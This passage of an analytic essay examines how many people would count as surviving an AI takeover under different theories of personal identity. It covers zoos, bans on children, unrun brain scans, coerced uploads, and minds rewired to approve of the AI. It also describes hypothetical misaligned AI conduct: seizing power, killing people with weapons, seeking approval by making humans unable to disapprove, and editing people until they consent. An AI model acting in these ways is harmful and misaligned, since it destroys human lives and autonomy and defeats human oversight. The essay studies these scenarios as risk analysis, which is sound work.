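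A zoo would save far fewer people. If an AI kept 5,000 people and let everyone else die, one person in 1.6 million would survive. Expected fatalities would round to 100%, but humanity would still exist.

Writers classify captivity in opposite ways. Levin's estimate groups zoo-like captivity with extinction. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve possible futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, and Innovation Vista's account of the book lists the one with a "zookeeper" AI under peaceful coexistence. Levin's grouping is reasonable for someone counting deaths among people now alive. It is less suitable for someone who cares about later generations, because captives can have descendants who get out. For example, Przewalski's horse died out in the wild in the 1960s, but zoos had bred it from about a dozen wild-caught ancestors, and herds now live in Mongolia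 again.

A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that putting humans in an alien zoo is much the same as taking the rest of the universe and leaving humanity alone. That is roughly true if the zoo is Earth and everyone lives in it, but not if it is an enclosure for 5,000 people.

### Lives without descendants

An AI might let everyone live out a normal life but prevent them from having children. Everyone now alive would survive on any theory of identity. The longest human life on record lasted 122 years, so the last person would probably die well within Greenblatt's 300-year limit. This seems to count as extinction under his 2025 rules, because the takeover caused the species to end, although in 2023 he did not count it as killing.

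If the last generation of humans died of old age, expected fatalities could be close to zero even though extinction was certain. The probability of extinction normally cannot exceed expected fatalities as a share of the population, but here that holds only if deaths from old age count as fatalities.

One of Greenblatt's readers distinguished two kinds of doom for this reason. In the first, everyone dies suddenly within the next hundred years. In the second, over the next five hundred years or more, far fewer people are born and thrive than otherwise would. The first would bring about the second, but the second could also happen on its own, and the reader considered it much more likely. An essay published by Imagining the Digital Future includes a version without any ban on children, in which people lose control unnoticed and dwindle over a generation.

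People living through such a decline might not feel that the AI had spared them. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what people do now, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would seem pointless to them if they knew nobody would live after them. If he is right, a count of early deaths leaves out much of the harm, because people who die of old age are harmed too.

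### Brains in storage

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, biological weapons kill most people, and drones then hunt down the survivors in bunkers and submarines. Robots scan the victims' brains and keep the copies "for future study or revival". According to a footnote, arguably only a few people died.

For that to be true, the scans would have to capture what makes each person who they are, somebody would have to run them, and the running copies would have to be the same people. Experts disagree even about the first condition. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists about a brain preserved with chemical fixatives and cold. The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that the brain's structure would be enough, in theory, to build a working emulation.

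The scientists were also more sharply divided than the median suggests. On a similar question, about whether anyone could in theory decode at least some long-term memories from such a brain, their answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Only about 7% to 12% of the scientists the team could reach replied, so the sample may not represent the field.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also told respondents to assume that the preservation had gone perfectly. But in *AI 2027* the robots scan people who are already dead, and brain tissue starts to break down soon after blood stops flowing. An AI might reconstruct some of the damaged tissue, but it could not recover information that no longer existed anywhere. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* found that 27.9% of the doctors surveyed considered revival at least somewhat plausible, and 47% considered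 it implausible.

Suppose the scans have a 40% chance of being good enough, and the AI has a 50% chance of ever running them:

chance that a stored person's mind runs again = 0.40 × 0.50 = 20%

A reader told Greenblatt that an AI could leave uploads paused until it met aliens who valued them, and that this would amount to death because such a meeting was so unlikely. Greenblatt agreed that leaving an upload paused forever amounts to death, but he thought running some uploads would take so few resources that an AI with any motive to run them would do so.

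Parfit and Olson could agree that a person does not survive as a copy that never runs. On Parfit's view, a mind can stop and later continue, as it does under deep anaesthesia, but if it never runs again, no later mind continues the earlier one. On Olson's view, the person died with the body, whatever happens to the copy.

Greenblatt's reply also leaves open how many people an AI would run. An AI that kept scans for study might want only some of them, or many copies of the same few. If it ran 1,000 copies each of eight million people, there would be eight billion minds, but at most 0.1% of humanity would have survived. Whether even those eight million would have survived is disputed. Bernard Williams pointed out in a 1956 lecture that if one man could wake up with the memories of Guy Fawkes, so could two, and they could not both be Fawkes. Parfit replied to such puzzles that being copied twice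 need not be as bad as dying, even if neither copy is strictly you.

Soares is stricter about what counts as survival in his replies to comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thinks aliens or simulators might plausibly restore people one day, but if an AI burned everyone's bodies, he would still say that everyone had died. He notes that most people believe in an afterlife, yet still warn their friends about deadly dangers without adding that the friends might live on. This approach is sensible for a warning but less helpful in a forecast, where a reader may want to know how likely restoration is.

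### Uploads that people come to accept

An AI might scan people without their consent and then run them in a pleasant virtual world. Greenblatt admits that it is hard to say whether this counts as death for people who would later accept it.

One participant in the discussion of his notes challenged this. The participant thought that most people, with their present beliefs, would consider such an upload closer to death than to survival, and suggested polling the public. Even so, an AI might reasonably judge that it knew better than people what they would want after thinking for a month.

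The participant also doubted that consent would mean much if the AI had arranged the options. Suppose it offers people death, a life in a bare shelter, or an upload with a standard of living a thousand times higher. Most people might choose the upload, but the AI is the reason they can't keep their old lives. Under Greenblatt's rules, people who made that choice fully informed would apparently count as survivors.

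Another reader thought that many religious people would prefer an ordinary death to being uploaded and traded to aliens, because they expect their souls to live on. If they would still prefer this on reflection, their uploads count as deaths under Greenblatt's rules. The same procedure could therefore count as death for one person and survival for another.

An uploaded person's later acceptance of the upload is good evidence only if the AI had no part in producing it. An AI that ran someone's mind could edit it until the person approved, or restart it and try different arguments until one worked. It matters what the person would have said before the upload, but after a takeover nobody could check the AI's account of that.

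Parfit's best-known thought experiment resembles uploading. A machine on Earth records every cell in your body, destroys the body, and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica. Parfit concluded that this was about as good as ordinary survival. On his view, an upload would be too, if a computer can be conscious. Olson thinks the traveller dies, but he allows that people might have practical reasons to care about the replica. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 54% of the philosophers who answered leaned towards the view that uploading is death, and about 27% towards the view that it is survival.

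Greenblatt's totals hardly depend on this because he expects few such uploads. He argues that an AI that cares about people's wishes would naturally avoid uploading those who consider it death. The other participant thought this was too specific an outcome to expect, since an AI or a buyer could value humans in many ways that don't involve leaving them as they are.

The effect of this disagreement is easy to calculate. Greenblatt expects half of humanity to survive a takeover. If a share *u* of those survivors were uploads made without consent, counting them as dead would give:

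expected fatalities = 50% + (50% × u)

The total is 55% if *u* is 10%, but 90% if *u* is 80%. If Greenblatt is right about how AIs would treat people, he is also right that the rule matters little.

### People altered until they approve

An AI could leave someone's body alive but rewire their brain so that they loved everything the AI did. On Olson's view, the person survives because the organism does, but Greenblatt counts this as a death.

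Parfit's view is closer to Greenblatt's, because it allows the connections between an earlier and a later mind to be strong or weak. One of his examples is a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. He fears he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document giving the land away and has his wife promise never to let his older self revoke it. If he later changes his mind, she may feel that the man she made the promise to is gone.

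A slow alteration is harder to judge. If an AI changed 1% of what remained of someone's original character each day, they would seem nearly the same from one day to the next, but after a year little would be left:

0.99³⁶⁵ = 3%

Greenblatt's rule concerns the result, so it counts this as death however slowly it happens. But people also change a great deal over an ordinary life, and an AI that talked to them every day could change them by persuasion alone. His requirement of informed consent is a partial answer, because it rules out secret rewiring but doesn't clearly rule out changes brought about by a very persuasive AI friend.

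### Wishes about humans that come from training

An AI would be most likely to alter people if it had picked up specific wishes about them in training, which is Greenblatt's third route to death. For example, if developers reward a system whenever a human approves of its work, it might learn to do good work, but it might also learn to seek approval for its own sake. While people can still correct the system, the easiest way for it to get approval is to be useful. Once it holds all power, it could get far more approval by making people unable to disapprove.

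An AI might also replace people. In *AI 2027*, after humanity dies, engineered creatures that resemble people about as much as corgis resemble wolves sit in office-like rooms. They watch readouts of the AIs' progress and excitedly approve of everything, which satisfies some of the drives Agent-4 acquired. A reader of Greenblatt's notes on the Redwood Research blog thought that if an AI took over with some trace of its developers' aims for it, it would nearly always run crude simulated humans that praised its work around the clock.

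Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction by this route at only 4%, for two reasons. First, an AI that examined its own aims would probably end up caring about something less specific than what happens to the particular people now alive. Second, it is unclear why anyone else would offer the AI something in exchange for harming a powerless group.

His first reason is fairly strong, since an AI that wants approval wouldn't need eight billion existing people if it could build creatures that approve more reliably. But that wouldn't keep people safe, because an AI that preferred substitutes would have no reason to protect people from its factories. Many of those deaths would then count under the second route, industrial expansion.

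The argument could also weaken Greenblatt's hope that an AI would be kind, if reflection would make the AI drop a wish to help the people now alive as readily as a wish to change them. He can answer that the kindness he has in mind is already general, because it means respecting what existing intelligent beings want.

Christiano treats friendly and hostile preferences more evenly than Greenblatt does. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says the tiny preference that decides people's fate could be for them to live or to die. An AI might, for example, "just not like humans very much". Greenblatt's figures imply that friendly preferences are far more likely. That is plausible for systems whose developers reward them for treating users well, but nobody has tested it on an AI with power over people.

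### Outcomes worse than death

Greenblatt also notes that an AI could leave people in a condition worse than death. He thinks this would probably happen if an AI carried out a threat against humans. An AI that acquired strange aims in training could also create worlds with more bad than good, though he expects these to be much less bad than worlds deliberately made to contain as much suffering as possible.

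A death toll is a poor measure of such outcomes. Suppose an ordinary life counts as 1, death as 0 and a life of torment as −10. The weight of ten is arbitrary. Compare a future in which half of humanity dies with one in which nobody dies but a tenth of people live in torment:

- half die: (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.5
- a tenth are in torment: (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −10) = −0.1

The second future has no deaths, or 10% if torment counts as death, but it is worse on this scale.

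Altering people's minds first might not spare them from suffering. In "The Self and the Future" (1970), Williams imagines being told that he will be tortured tomorrow, but that someone will first replace his memories with different ones. He argues that he would still be afraid, and with reason. If he is right, a person could still be the one who suffers after an AI has completely remade them, even though they would already count as dead under Greenblatt's rules.

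### One future under seven rules

Suppose an AI takes over, and everyone now alive ends up in one of these groups:

- 1% die in the seizure of power.
- 1% live in shelters, unaltered.
- 10% live in shelters after the AI has rewired them to approve of it.
- 8% give informed consent to an upload.
- 20% become uploads without being asked, but would accept it on reflection.
- 10% become uploads without being asked and would never accept it.
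- 50% exist only as brain scans that nobody ever runs.

All the uploads are running, and the AI has not altered them. The table counts the survivors under seven rules.

| Who counts as a survivor | Calculation | Survival rate | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a living body or a stored brain scan | 100 − 1 | 99% | 7.9 billion |
| Anyone whose mind is running, however altered | 99 − 50 | 49% | 3.9 billion |
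| Anyone whose running mind keeps its memories and character (Parfit) | 1 + 8 + 20 + 10 | 39% | 3.1 billion |
| Anyone who is alive by Greenblatt's rules | 1 + 8 + 20 | 29% | 2.3 billion |
| Anyone whose body is alive (Olson) | 1 + 10 | 11% | 880 million |
| Anyone unaltered who keeps their body or consented to an upload beforehand | 1 + 8 | 9% | 720 million |
| Anyone whose body is alive and whose character is unaltered | 1 | 1% | 80 million |

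Whether humanity counts as extinct depends less on the counting rule, because the unaltered people in shelters count as survivors under every rule. The rule would matter more if the AI stopped everyone in the shelters from having children. Counting only living bodies, humanity would then be expected to go extinct within about 120 years, but under Greenblatt's rules it would not be extinct as long as the AI kept running uploads that people had accepted.
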